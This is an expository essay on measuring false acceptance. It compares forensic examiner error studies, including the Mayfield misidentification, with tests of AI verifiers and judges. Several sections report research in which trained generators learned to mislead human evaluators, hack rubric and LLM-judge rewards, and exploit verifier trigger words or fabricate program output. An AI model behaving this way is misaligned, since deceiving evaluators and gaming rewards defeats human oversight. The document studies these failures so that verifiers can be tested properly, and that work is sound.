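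Studies of bullets and cartridge cases suggested an error rate of about 2% per comparison. At that rate, the chance of at least one false match is 18.3% over 10 independent comparisons, about 26% over 15, and 86.7% over 100. These figures are only a rough illustration. Vanderplas and colleagues found no black-box study of wire cuts, and the 2% may already include some hidden comparisons because examiners also have to align bullets.

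The same arithmetic applies to database searches. To keep the chance of a false match below 10% in a search of 1,000 entries, the error rate per comparison would have to be about 1 in 10,000. Vanderplas and colleagues therefore want examiners to disclose how many entries they searched and how many candidates the search returned. In a later talk, Vanderplas (2025) said that Oregon runs most of its firearms evidence through a database first and forwards the promising leads to its three examiners. She warned that this could produce false positives by design. Anyone who relies on an AI verifier similarly needs to know how many attempts were made, because an answer that passed on the first attempt looks the same as one that passed on the twentieth.

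### The dispute over training on human feedback

Unlike repeated attempts, training changes the generator, making the kinds of output that earned approval more common. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the generator to get high scores from it. If people sometimes approve wrong answers because the answers sound convincing, the reward model may learn to do the same, and training might then make the generator's answers more convincing rather than more correct.

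*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this with human evaluators. In one task, a generator based on Llama-2-7B read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, a generator based on DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote programs. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked, and could run it on their own tests.

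For question answering, the researchers tried two reward models. A task-specific one had learned from people's evaluations of similar arguments, and a general one from users' preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for the task, which roughly imitated how the students checked programs. In all three settings, people's false acceptance rate rose:

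| Setting | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Question answering, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly changed how often the generators were right. The rates cover only questions that the generator got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of questions cannot explain the rise. Each question in the question-answering task had only one wrong option, so the generator gave the same wrong answer before and after training, and only its arguments changed.

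Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after the generator was trained, so the rise was also not due to a few gullible people. They did not spend less time on the trained generator's work. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the resulting generator misled people far less often. After RLHF, the generator's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. Its wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test that a student wrote, whereas wrong programs from before training typically failed the first test.

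In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute that this was ordinary RLHF. They found in the code that, during training, the question-answering generator was given at most 482 tokens (words or parts of words) of each passage, though the passages average about 5,000. They had GPT-4o check whether the shortened passage in each training example contained enough information to determine the answer, and it judged that 88.6% did not. The reward models were not given the passage at all. If the generator cannot find the right answer and the reward model cannot recognise it, training can raise the score only by making the argument sound better.

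The original study's first author defended the design by saying that human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations, and that the original paper never mentions the missing text. So even if the restriction was deliberate, readers of the paper could not have known about it.

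The critics then repaired one of the three settings, question answering with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the generator and the reward model, replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, which can read longer texts, and had the generator reason before answering. In their rerun of the original set-up, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. After the repairs, both rose, and accuracy went from 49% to 72%.

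However, this doesn't show that the missing text caused the original result. When Chandna and colleagues withheld the text again but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. They still attribute that pattern entirely to the missing text, but their experiment doesn't support this, because another change, perhaps the newer model, was enough to remove the pattern.

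They also ran no new tests with people, so nobody knows how the repairs affected the false acceptance rate. A generator can be right more often and still be more convincing when it is wrong. They did not repair the setting where the rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, though its reward model also lacked the passage. Their criticism applies less to the programming result. That set-up cut off roughly a third of the task descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

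The critics accept that optimising for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them, and they do not dispute that the evaluators accepted more wrong answers. They doubt that standard training would have produced such a generator. They seem to be right about the question-answering results, so the 24-point rise is not an estimate of the general effect of RLHF. The experiment does support the claim that training with a reward that cannot distinguish correct answers from wrong ones can make the wrong ones more convincing to people. Such a reward is an odd choice for reading comprehension, but it may be hard to avoid in fields where nobody can check the answers.

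### Training on the verdicts of AI judges

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions. A verifier checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share it marked as met. Some runs used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and others a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the same answers but did not influence training.

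Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of the generator's newly credited criteria that all three panel members considered unmet. With the weak verifier, this share grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

This share is a false discovery rate, which can also grow when the generator runs out of genuine improvements. If that were the only cause here, the weak verifier's scores should have levelled off with the panel's, but they kept rising after the panel's had stopped. On a separate medical benchmark, the generator trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450. If the panel makes some of the same mistakes as the weak verifier, the true shares are higher.

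The strong verifier made the same kinds of mistakes as the weak one, but about a seventh as often. For example, both gave credit when an answer met just one part of a criterion or left a required claim unstated. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a better verifier cannot make up for an incomplete list of criteria. Even when a model was trained with the strong verifier, judges who did not use the list preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts, according to Gupta and Joshi. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and less concise.

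Judges that reason before scoring might be harder to exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to agree with a larger reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained generators on the small judges' scores. Generators trained on judges without reasoning ended up with high scores from those judges but poor scores from the reference judge. This happened at every judge size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, though later with larger judges.

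With reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores rose as well. But the researchers read more than 100 outputs of one such generator, based on Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it had learned to write text that scored highly without doing what the user had asked. The generator also beat the baseline model in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on an outside benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to target this behavior did not help.

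A second, stronger judge is therefore not a safe substitute for ground truth, because it can share the weakness the generator learned to exploit. Testing the judges on a fixed set of outputs would have done little to reveal this problem. Liu and colleagues found that trained judges with and without reasoning agreed with the reference about equally well on such a set, but had very different effects on the generators.

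### Random and learnable errors

Some false acceptances do little harm in training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. With random errors, the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. With systematic errors, the chance of acceptance depends on the question or on some feature of the answer, such as a word or a format. If the generator can produce that feature, the error is learnable.

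If the verifier accepts a random 20% of wrong answers, all kinds of wrong answer earn the same small reward on average, and correct answers still earn more. According to Gupta and Joshi, random errors multiply the advantage of correct answers by the Youden index. As long as the index is above 0, the generator should still learn in the right direction, but more slowly.

Now suppose the verifier accepts wrong answers only if they contain a certain word, and that 2% of them do. Its false acceptance rate is 2%, a tenth of the rate in the random case. But wrong answers with the word get more reward than those without it, so training makes the word more common. Once every answer contains it, the false acceptance rate is 100%, and the verifier's verdicts no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

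Egashira and colleagues added both kinds of error to a program that verified sums of decimal numbers, and used it to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B. With a correct verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. Moderate random errors delayed this rise but hardly changed the final accuracy. When the verifier accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off early, at 64.3% in the run that Gupta and Joshi cite. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%.

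"Certainly" and "python" had such different effects because of what the model learned to write along with them. An answer that opens with "Certainly" can still contain correct arithmetic, but with "python" the model learned to write something that resembled a program and then make up the program's output.

A verifier's false acceptance rate at the start of training did not predict how much harm it did. One verifier accepted wrong answers that were close to the correct one on either side. By about step 50 it accepted nearly every wrong answer, and learning stalled. Another accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, so it began with a lower false acceptance rate, but it did more harm. It probably trained the generator to err consistently in one direction.

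False rejections that the generator could learn to avoid were much less harmful, because it gained by avoiding them. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all the correct ones. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to write answers whose language the detection software misidentified. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

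Using a correct verifier at every tenth step prevented most of the stalling, but preventing a collapse required one at every second step. Even then, the faulty verifier's false acceptance rate usually rose to 100%, because the generator learned to include the trigger as well as do the arithmetic correctly. The faulty verifier would therefore accept any mistakes the generator still made.

These errors were artificial and easy to find. Gupta and Joshi's survey suggests that generators find other verifiers' errors less reliably. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted eight biases in an AI judge. Generators exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, but never the other two. Some natural weaknesses are easy to exploit. In another study in the survey, 94% of a generator's outputs turned into a stock phrase that its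 judge tended to approve.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) provides a counterexample. It studies naturally occurring gaps in the tests for short Python programs. Gupta and Joshi report that these gaps inflated the reward during training but did not reduce accuracy on new problems, and that the share of programs wrongly accepted did not grow over 800 steps. A generator may be unable to exploit a gap that is specific to one task, whereas a word or tone that works on every task is much easier to learn.

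### Where the forensic comparison fails

Large fingerprint databases and generators with many attempts both produce convincing wrong answers by supplying so many candidates that some are bound to resemble the right one. But a database is not trained on examiners' decisions, so if examiners tend to overlook a certain difference between prints, prints with that difference do not become more common. The results of a black-box study therefore remain informative as long as the prints, the search software and the examiners' methods stay roughly the same.

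A trained generator learns from its verifier. One run of the arithmetic experiment used 500 steps with 256 answers each, or 128,000 verdicts. Over that many verdicts, the generator can learn to exploit any consistent weakness in the verifier, even one that rarely appeared in the outputs used to test the verifier before training. A false acceptance rate measured before training may therefore no longer apply afterward, and it has to be measured again.

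Verifying a generator's work is more like examining documents for forgery than matching fingerprints. A forger wants the document to pass, practises the features that examiners are known to check, and can learn from forgeries that failed. A court that knew how often an examiner missed clumsy forgeries would still know little about how often they missed skilled ones. But a forger rarely learns the outcome of more than a few examinations, whereas a generator may have trained on many thousands of verdicts from the same verifier that later approves its work.

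## Building a test with known answers

The black-box studies that PCAST asked for need items with known correct answers. Forensic researchers have run such studies on thousands of fingerprint, bullet and cartridge case comparisons. Anyone testing an AI judge faces most of the same choices that affected their results.

### The fingerprint and firearms studies

After the mistaken identification in the Madrid bombing case, the FBI and Noblis, a scientific non-profit, organised the first large test of fingerprint examiners. Ulery and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each from a pool of 744. Both prints came from the same finger in 520 pairs and from different fingers in the other 224. Examiners decided whether the latent print was good enough to use and, if so, whether the pair was an identification,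 an exclusion or inconclusive. They wrongly declared an identification in 6 of 4,083 comparisons of non-matching prints, a false positive rate of 0.1%, and wrongly excluded 7.5% of matching prints.

The National Institute of Justice's *History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* wrongly describes the 0.1% false positive rate as the share of declared identifications that were wrong, which is the false discovery rate. The counts reproduced in Hendricks and Neumann's *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies* (2019) give a false discovery rate of 6 in 3,669, or 0.16%.

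*Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) tested 173 volunteers, who made 8,640 comparisons, half between bullets and half between cartridge cases. The estimated false positive rate was 0.656% for bullets, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.305% to 1.42%, and 0.933% for cartridge cases. The false negative rate was 2.87% for bullets and 1.87% for cartridge cases.

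The newest fingerprint study addresses the concern that larger databases produce more convincing lookalikes. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) took their pairs from searches of the FBI's current database, which is larger than the one used for the 2011 study. The 156 examiners gave 14,224 responses and wrongly declared an identification in 0.2% of their responses to non-matching pairs. The researchers found no evidence that this rate had risen since 2011. One examiner made most of the errors, so a slightly different group could have produced a noticeably different rate.

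All these rates include inconclusive verdicts in the total but never count them as errors.

### Establishing the correct answers

Forensic researchers know the right answers because they control where the evidence comes from. Ulery and colleagues used latent prints that 21 people had left under controlled conditions. Monson and colleagues fired 28,250 rounds from pistols and recorded which pistol fired each one. The researchers who handled these specimens had no contact with the examiners, so they could not give the answers away.

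A generator's natural mistakes are unlabeled, so someone has to check its outputs afterwards, preferably someone with more expertise, time or information than the verifier under test. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five sets of long solutions to hard problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, a constructed language. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or marked its specific errors. On some of these tasks, experts did better than the best models tested, so the sets can be used to test those models as verifiers.

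An existing record can sometimes replace the expert. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether AI judges notice that an answer cites an outdated document. It used technical standards for the internet, whose publisher records which document replaced which and when. An answer that calls a document current after the date it was replaced is wrong, so nobody has to label it by hand.

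Ground truth also has to be independent of the system under test. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tests an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. Twelve experts scored the same videos without seeing the AI's scores. A researcher then decided on the correct scores after reading the experts' ratings and discussion and the AI's commentary. The AI's scores differed from the researcher's by 0.55 points on average, and from the experts' unaided consensus by 0.85. The researcher's scores may have been more accurate than the consensus, but the AI's commentary may also have pulled them towards the AI's scores. Dong and colleagues therefore treat the comparison with the unaided consensus as the main one.

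### Choosing the wrong items

A test with easy wrong items gives a low false acceptance rate for almost any verifier. Ulery and colleagues avoided this by searching a database of 580 million fingers for prints that resembled each latent print, then choosing non-matching pairs from the difficult comparisons. Monson and colleagues mostly used pistols with consecutively made parts, because a worn tool can leave similar marks on successive parts. They also chose steel ammunition, which takes marks less readily than brass.

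Commercial proficiency tests, which examiners take to keep their laboratories accredited, have often been easier. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) reports that error rates on one major provider's firearms tests are usually 1% or less, and that the provider's president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make tests easier. In 2023 the provider sent out a harder test. Examiners had to say whether any of four bullets came from a particular gun, and none did. Three came from one other gun, and examiners wrongly matched these to the first gun in 161 of 840 responses (19.2%). The fourth came from a different type of firearm, and only 1 of 279 examiners matched it. Averaging over all four bullets would lower the false positive rate to 14.5%, even though examiners' accuracy on the difficult comparisons would be unchanged. Testers should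 therefore report results separately for each level of difficulty.

The absence of any match may also have mattered in that test. A committee of the examiners' professional association found that irrelevant information or expectations had influenced some of the wrong answers. An examiner who expects one of the bullets to match has a reason to settle for the closest one. In a closed-set design, where a match is always present, settling for the closest is usually right, so the test doesn't measure whether the examiner can recognise that nothing matches. This design tends to underestimate false positives.

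Monson and colleagues used an open-set design, in which a questioned item may have no match. The share of matching items varied between 20% and 46%, so examiners could not work out the answers by counting. In the newest fingerprint study, 80 of each examiner's 100 pairs did not match. To and Cuellar (2026) note in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* that the examiners did not know this proportion.

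A test of false acceptance should show an AI judge one answer at a time, and that answer may be right or wrong. It should not be a closed-set test, in which the judge picks the better of two answers and one is always right.

The wrong answers should come from the generator whose work the verifier will check, on the tasks that generator will perform. They should be found in a random sample of its outputs, taken before the verifier has seen them. Outputs that the verifier rejected are a poor substitute, even though many are known to be wrong, because they include only the errors it caught. Checking a random sample takes a lot of work when errors are rare. If 5% of outputs are wrong, experts would have to check about 4,000 to find 200 wrong ones.

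### Volunteers and missing answers

In the firearms study, ten of the 173 examiners made all 20 false identifications of bullets, and two of them made eight of the 20. Without those two, the share of non-matching bullets wrongly identified would have been 0.43% instead of 0.70%. The measured rate therefore depends heavily on whether the few error-prone examiners take part.

Most participants in these studies volunteered. *Latent Print Examiner Black Box Study 2022* (2023), the newest fingerprint study, recruited through an open call. In the firearms study, 256 examiners expressed interest, but about a third dropped out before the test. Examiners who doubt their own ability may be less likely to volunteer and more likely to drop out. If so, the error rate among those who remain is lower than the rate among examiners in general.

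Rules about who may take part can have the same effect. Khan and Carriquiry (2022), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, criticise the firearms study for admitting only members of the examiners' association who worked in accredited public laboratories. They looked up 60 firearms experts who had served as witnesses, and only 38.3% were both association members and public employees. But the rules seem to have been looser in practice, because Monson and colleagues write that membership was not required, and 18 participants said their laboratories were not accredited. The study did exclude examiners outside the United States and those at the FBI.

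Missing answers cause a similar problem. Suppose 100 examiners each receive 100 non-matching items. Ninety are careful and wrongly call a match on 1% of the items they answer, while ten are careless and do so on 20%. If everyone answers every item, there are 290 errors in 10,000 answers, or 2.9%. If the careless examiners stop after 20 items, there are 130 errors in 9,200 answers, and the rate falls to 1.4%. It falls further if examiners skip the items they find hardest.

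Khan and Carriquiry found evidence in a palm print study that the examiners who made a disproportionate share of the errors also left more items unanswered. Of the examiners, 44% answered none of the items used to calculate the false positive rate, and the rest left 37% of theirs unanswered. In *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* (2023), they later estimated that an error rate reported as 0.4% could be at least 8.4% after allowing for the missing answers. That estimate depends on assumptions about the missing answers, and they do not present their models as a solution. The estimate mainly shows that we can learn little from the 0.4% about the examiners who did not answer.

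Monson and colleagues suggest that their error rates may be an upper limit for real casework because their specimens were harder than usual. Hard specimens do raise the error rate, but self-selection may lower it by an unknown amount, so the rates are not guaranteed to be an upper limit. *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (2024), by the statistician Maria Cuellar and her colleagues, reviewed 28 validation studies and concluded that their flaws made them invalid. Cuellar told Undark, in *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026), that this means nobody knows how often examiners are wrong, not that they are bad at their work.

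Developers of an AI judge can choose which model, prompt and settings to test and which results to publish. People who check AI outputs can decline to take a test, so the tester should select them at random from those who do the job and record how many drop out.

AI judges also leave items unanswered, for example by refusing or by giving a reply the software cannot read, as Qwen3-4B often did in the experiment on descriptive notes. Suppose a judge gives usable verdicts on 44% of wrong answers and accepts a tenth of those. Its false acceptance rate is 4.4% if it would have rejected all the others, and 60.4% if it would have accepted them all. Shah and colleagues counted unreadable replies as errors by the judge, on both wrong and correct answers. A tester who knows how the real system handles unreadable verdicts can instead count them that way, for example as acceptances if the system lets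 the output through by default.

Forbidding people to skip items only partly prevents missing responses. Participants in the newest fingerprint study could not skip or reorder pairs, but some stopped early, and about 9% of the assigned responses are missing.

A verifier may also give a different verdict when it checks the same item again. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners after about seven months. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications, and most of the decisions that changed became inconclusive. Repeating items is much cheaper with an AI judge, and it shows how much of the difference between its verdicts on two versions of an answer could be random variation.

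### Blind testing in ordinary work

People may take more care when they know someone is testing them. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes a study by the US Centers for Disease Control in which most clinical laboratories scored perfectly on announced tests. When the researchers disguised the samples as ordinary work, the same laboratories scored at least 27 percentage points lower. For the announced tests, some laboratories had assigned their most experienced staff, repeated the analysis or sent the sample elsewhere for a second opinion.

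The Houston Forensic Science Center began disguising tests as casework in 2015. Its analysts know that some cases are tests, but not which ones. By late 2016, the programme covered five sections of the laboratory (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2016). *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hund, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that analysts completed 901 blind samples between 2015 and 2018 and recognised only 51 as tests.

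To make a mock firearms case, staff in a separate quality division fire a gun that the police plan to destroy, a colleague's own gun or one from the laboratory's collection. They mark the bullets and cartridge cases with ink visible only under ultraviolet light, so that they can identify the items later, and package them like police evidence. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of 51 such cases. Examiners made no false identifications in 143 comparisons of items from different guns, but they reached the correct conclusion in only 37 and called the other 106 inconclusive. Two examiners had to agree on each conclusion, so the results describe the laboratory's procedure rather than any one examiner.

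A blind test can reveal failures that a test of comparisons alone would miss. CSAFE (2025), a forensic statistics centre at Iowa State University, says the Houston laboratory slipped 376 fingerprints into 144 mock cases over two years. It reports no false positives, but examiners concluded that 41% of the test prints had no match even though the right finger was in the database. Only two of these errors occurred when the search software had returned the right candidate. In nearly all the other cases, the examiners apparently never saw the matching print, a failure that a study using ready-made pairs could not have detected.

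Blind tests are hard to disguise. Undark reports that one Houston examiner recognised a test because the gun smelled too old, and that mock bullets tend to look cleaner than bullets that have passed through a person and hit a wall. In a Dutch police laboratory, examiners spotted 3 of 21 blind tests because each contained cartridge cases from more than one gun, which was unusual in their work.

A 2025 analysis of the Houston data found that examiners who recognised a test were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive". Nicholas Scurich, who led the analysis, told Undark that this was direct proof that examiners behave differently when they know they are being tested. Other researchers dispute that, and the journal that published the analysis has opened an investigation. The data came from 11 examiners, and recognition was not randomised, so something odd about a specimen might have both given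 the test away and made the comparison harder. The clinical laboratory study is stronger evidence because it compared announced and disguised tests in the same laboratories.

The programme also needs staff and time. In Houston, a separate quality division prepares the mock cases, and case managers handle communication between the police and the analysts so that analysts cannot ring a detective and discover that a case is fake. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma* reports that the laboratory managed this without a substantial budget increase, but smaller laboratories may lack the staff. The yield is also low, with the firearms section receiving about one mock case a month.

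Blind tests should be much easier to run on AI verifiers. Ulery and colleagues thought it might be infeasible to slip test items into casework that involves physical evidence, but possible where all the work is electronic, as an AI verifier's is. A program can insert an output with a known error into the ordinary queue, in the usual format, and record the verdict. If 5% of a queue of 1,000 outputs a week were planted, the tester would collect 50 verdicts a week. The program must also remove the planted outputs before anyone uses them, just as Houston must keep its mock cartridge cases out of the national ballistics database.

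### How planted errors can mislead

Dong and colleagues tested whether people would notice bad advice from an AI judge, EduPanel, by changing some of its scores by at least two points. The 12 experts first scored the teaching videos alone. They then saw EduPanel's scores and comments, said how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers warned the experts that EduPanel could be wrong but did not mention the changed scores.

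The experts agreed less with the planted scores than with correct ones. For a randomly chosen planted score and correct score, the experts' agreement rating would be lower for the planted one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study did not define how much agreement counts as acceptance, so this figure is not a false acceptance rate. It also probably overstates how well the experts would detect the AI's own errors. The researchers dropped eight of the 34 planted errors because the experts had not clearly agreed on the right score or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. They also left out six scores that the AI itself had got wrong by more than a point, which were the errors a real user would have faced.

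Planted errors can be too easy to catch because they do not fit the surrounding work. Suppose a correct solution multiplies 12 by 15 to get 180, then divides by 4 to get 45. If someone changes the 180 to 190 and leaves the rest, a verifier can notice that 190 divided by 4 is not 45 without understanding the problem. But if the problem called for division by 5 and the generator misread it as 4, all the arithmetic is correct even though the answer is wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that strong generators tend to make mistakes like this, which are consistent with the rest of the solution. People's natural mistakes may also be harder to spot than planted ones, since GPT-4o accepted a far larger share of failed contest programs than of short functions with mostly planted bugs.

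Planted errors can also be too hard to detect. For some of its sets, FindTheFlaws selected examples adversarially, which favours flaws that models have trouble with. For others, models inserted the flaws, and people reviewed and sometimes rewrote them. Both kinds of set are useful for comparing verifiers, but a verifier's false acceptance rate on them may be higher or lower than in ordinary use. The sets also focus on errors that make the final conclusion wrong, so they are less informative about smaller faults.

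One safeguard is to collect a modest number of natural errors too and compare how often the verifier accepts each kind. If it accepts 5% of planted errors and 30% of natural ones, the planted errors are too easy to catch to be used for estimating the false acceptance rate. They may still be useful for routine checks, since a sudden rise in the number accepted would suggest a problem with the verifier.

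### Matched controls and the four-version design

A verifier may reject a wrong answer for a reason unrelated to the error. In the test of outdated citations, a judge could catch every fault by objecting to any old document. Shah and colleagues therefore paired each wrong answer with three correct ones. The first cited the newer document. The second cited the old document, but for a question about a date before its replacement. The third cited an old document that a newer one had updated but not replaced, so it still applied. In a pilot, an open model with 32 billion parameters flagged almost every old citation whatever the date, so it would have looked like an excellent verifier if tested only on the wrong answers.

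These controls were not perfect, because the abstract of a replacement document usually repeats much of the original's, while the abstract of an update doesn't. A judge could have used this difference to tell replacements from updates without establishing whether the old document still applied. Shah and colleagues noticed the difference only after running the test.

The same idea can measure the effect of polish. Each question gets a correct answer and a wrong one, and each answer gets a plain version and a polished one. Suppose a tester prepares 200 questions in this way and an AI judge gives the following verdicts:

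| | Plain version accepted | Polished version accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 40 of 200 (20%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Correct answer | 160 of 200 (80%) | 176 of 200 (88%) |

Polishing the answers raised the false acceptance rate by 10 percentage points, although the judge's overall accuracy fell only from 80% to 79%. Interpreting this result also requires knowing how often the judge accepted correct answers. Here, polish made the judge more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers, so stricter instructions might offset much of the effect. If acceptance had risen only for wrong answers, polish would have been hiding errors, and stricter instructions would make the judge reject more correct answers.

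Both versions contain the same wrong answer, so the tester can also count how often the verdict changed between them. Suppose the judge accepted 28 wrong answers only when polished and 8 only when plain. If polish made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in 800 tests.

Rewriting an answer can change its content as well as its presentation. A model asked to polish a wrong answer might correct it, and a model asked to simplify a correct one might drop a necessary step. Someone who knows the subject should therefore compare the versions, ideally without knowing which answers are supposed to be wrong. The same model should also produce both the plain and the polished version by rewriting the original answer. If the plain version is the generator's unedited text, any effect might come from the rewriting model's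 habits of wording.

The tester can measure how polish affects false acceptance by comparing two versions of the same wrong answer, one more polished than the other. The wrong answer therefore doesn't have to be nearly identical to the correct one, so the tester can use a generator's natural mistakes instead of planting errors in correct answers.

An AI judge can see all four versions of a question if each appears in a fresh session with no memory of the others. A person would recognise the question, so each person should see only one version of it. Four groups of reviewers can judge every version of every question if each group gets a different set of 50 questions in each version and the sets rotate between groups.

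Polish in this design combines several features. If the polished answers are longer, more confident and better formatted, the tester cannot attribute the 10 points to any one of them. To separate length from confidence, the tester needs four versions of each wrong answer: short and hesitant, short and confident, long and hesitant, and long and confident. Adding formatting would double the number to eight. It probably takes less work to test all the features together first and separate them only if the combination has an effect, although two features with opposite effects could cancel out and go unnoticed.

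## Controlling what the verifier knows before it judges

A verifier usually has information beyond the work it has to judge, such as who produced the work, what someone else concluded about it, or which verdict people expect. Unlike polish, this information is not part of the work, but it can also change the verdict on the same work. The best-documented example is the fingerprint error in the Madrid bombing case.

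### The Mayfield identification

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and sent the prints to other countries through Interpol. The US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General later reconstructed how the FBI handled one of them. An examiner named Green searched a database of millions of prints, and the software returned 20 candidates, including Brandon Mayfield, the Oregon lawyer. On 19 March Green concluded that the print was Mayfield's. A second examiner, Massey, verified the identification, and the head of the unit, Wieners, reviewed it and agreed.

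On 13 April the FBI learned that the Spanish laboratory's comparison with Mayfield's prints was negative. The FBI sent Wieners to Madrid to defend the identification and arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May an independent expert working for the court agreed with the FBI. That same day, the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. The FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May, after Mayfield had spent two weeks in custody.

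Four experienced examiners had made the same mistake, and bias was not the only reason. The Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* begins with how similar the prints were. Mayfield's print was a close non-match, since ten features of the crime-scene print fitted both men's fingers in position and in the number of ridges between them.

Mayfield's print then changed how Green read the crime-scene print. Before the search, Green had marked seven features in it, each a place where a ridge ends or splits. After seeing Mayfield's print, he changed the type or position of five of them, which made them fit Mayfield's print better. Daoud's prints later showed that Green had been right the first time about four of the five. Green also marked five features that don't exist on Daoud's finger, which raised the apparent matches from 10 to 15. The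 Office of the Inspector General calls this circular reasoning, in which the examiner reads details of the clear print into the blurred one, then counts them as agreement between the two.

The FBI examiners were just as selective with the finest details, such as pores and the edges of ridges. They counted shapes that agreed with Mayfield's print and attributed the rest to ordinary distortion. Wieners found one pair of dots very persuasive, but most of the FBI's prints of Mayfield's finger didn't show them.

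There is less evidence that the first verdict swayed the colleagues who checked it. A panel of seven fingerprint experts concluded that knowing Green's verdict had "tainted" the later examinations. The Office of the Inspector General did not find enough evidence to conclude this about Massey, who declined an interview and left no notes. He had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding, and he did not depend on Green for assignments or promotion. Wieners admitted that his respect for both colleagues biased his review, but he was not the formal verifier and did not do a full examination.

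The investigators also gave weight to the court's expert, who agreed with the FBI even though he had no colleagues there to please. This makes pressure from colleagues a less likely explanation, but the FBI's earlier verdict may still have influenced him. He knew what the FBI had concluded, and later recalled that his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". Nobody knows whether he would have made the same mistake if he hadn't known.

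Other information, irrelevant to whether the ridges matched, made the error harder to correct. The laboratory did not know Mayfield's religion when it identified him, but by the time the Spanish objected, its examiners had learned that he was a Muslim who had represented a convicted terrorist. Wieners admitted that if the suspect had not had this background, the laboratory might have looked again more sceptically and caught the error.

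### Experiments on misleading context

In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) tested how often context changes a verdict, which the Mayfield case alone cannot show. They gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the same examiner had declared a match in casework about five years earlier. A colleague told the examiner that this was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case, but asked the examiner to ignore that and judge only the prints. Only one examiner repeated the original identification. Three said that the prints came from different people, and one could not decide.

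Some examiners would have changed their minds without the story. In the retest by Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications after seven months. At that rate, at least four of five examiners would change their minds by chance in only about one in 1,500 experiments, so the story probably had an effect. But the study had no comparison group, the pairs may have been harder than average, and five examiners are far too few to estimate the size of the effect. The story also pushed examiners towards rejecting true matches, so the experiment didn't directly measure false acceptances.

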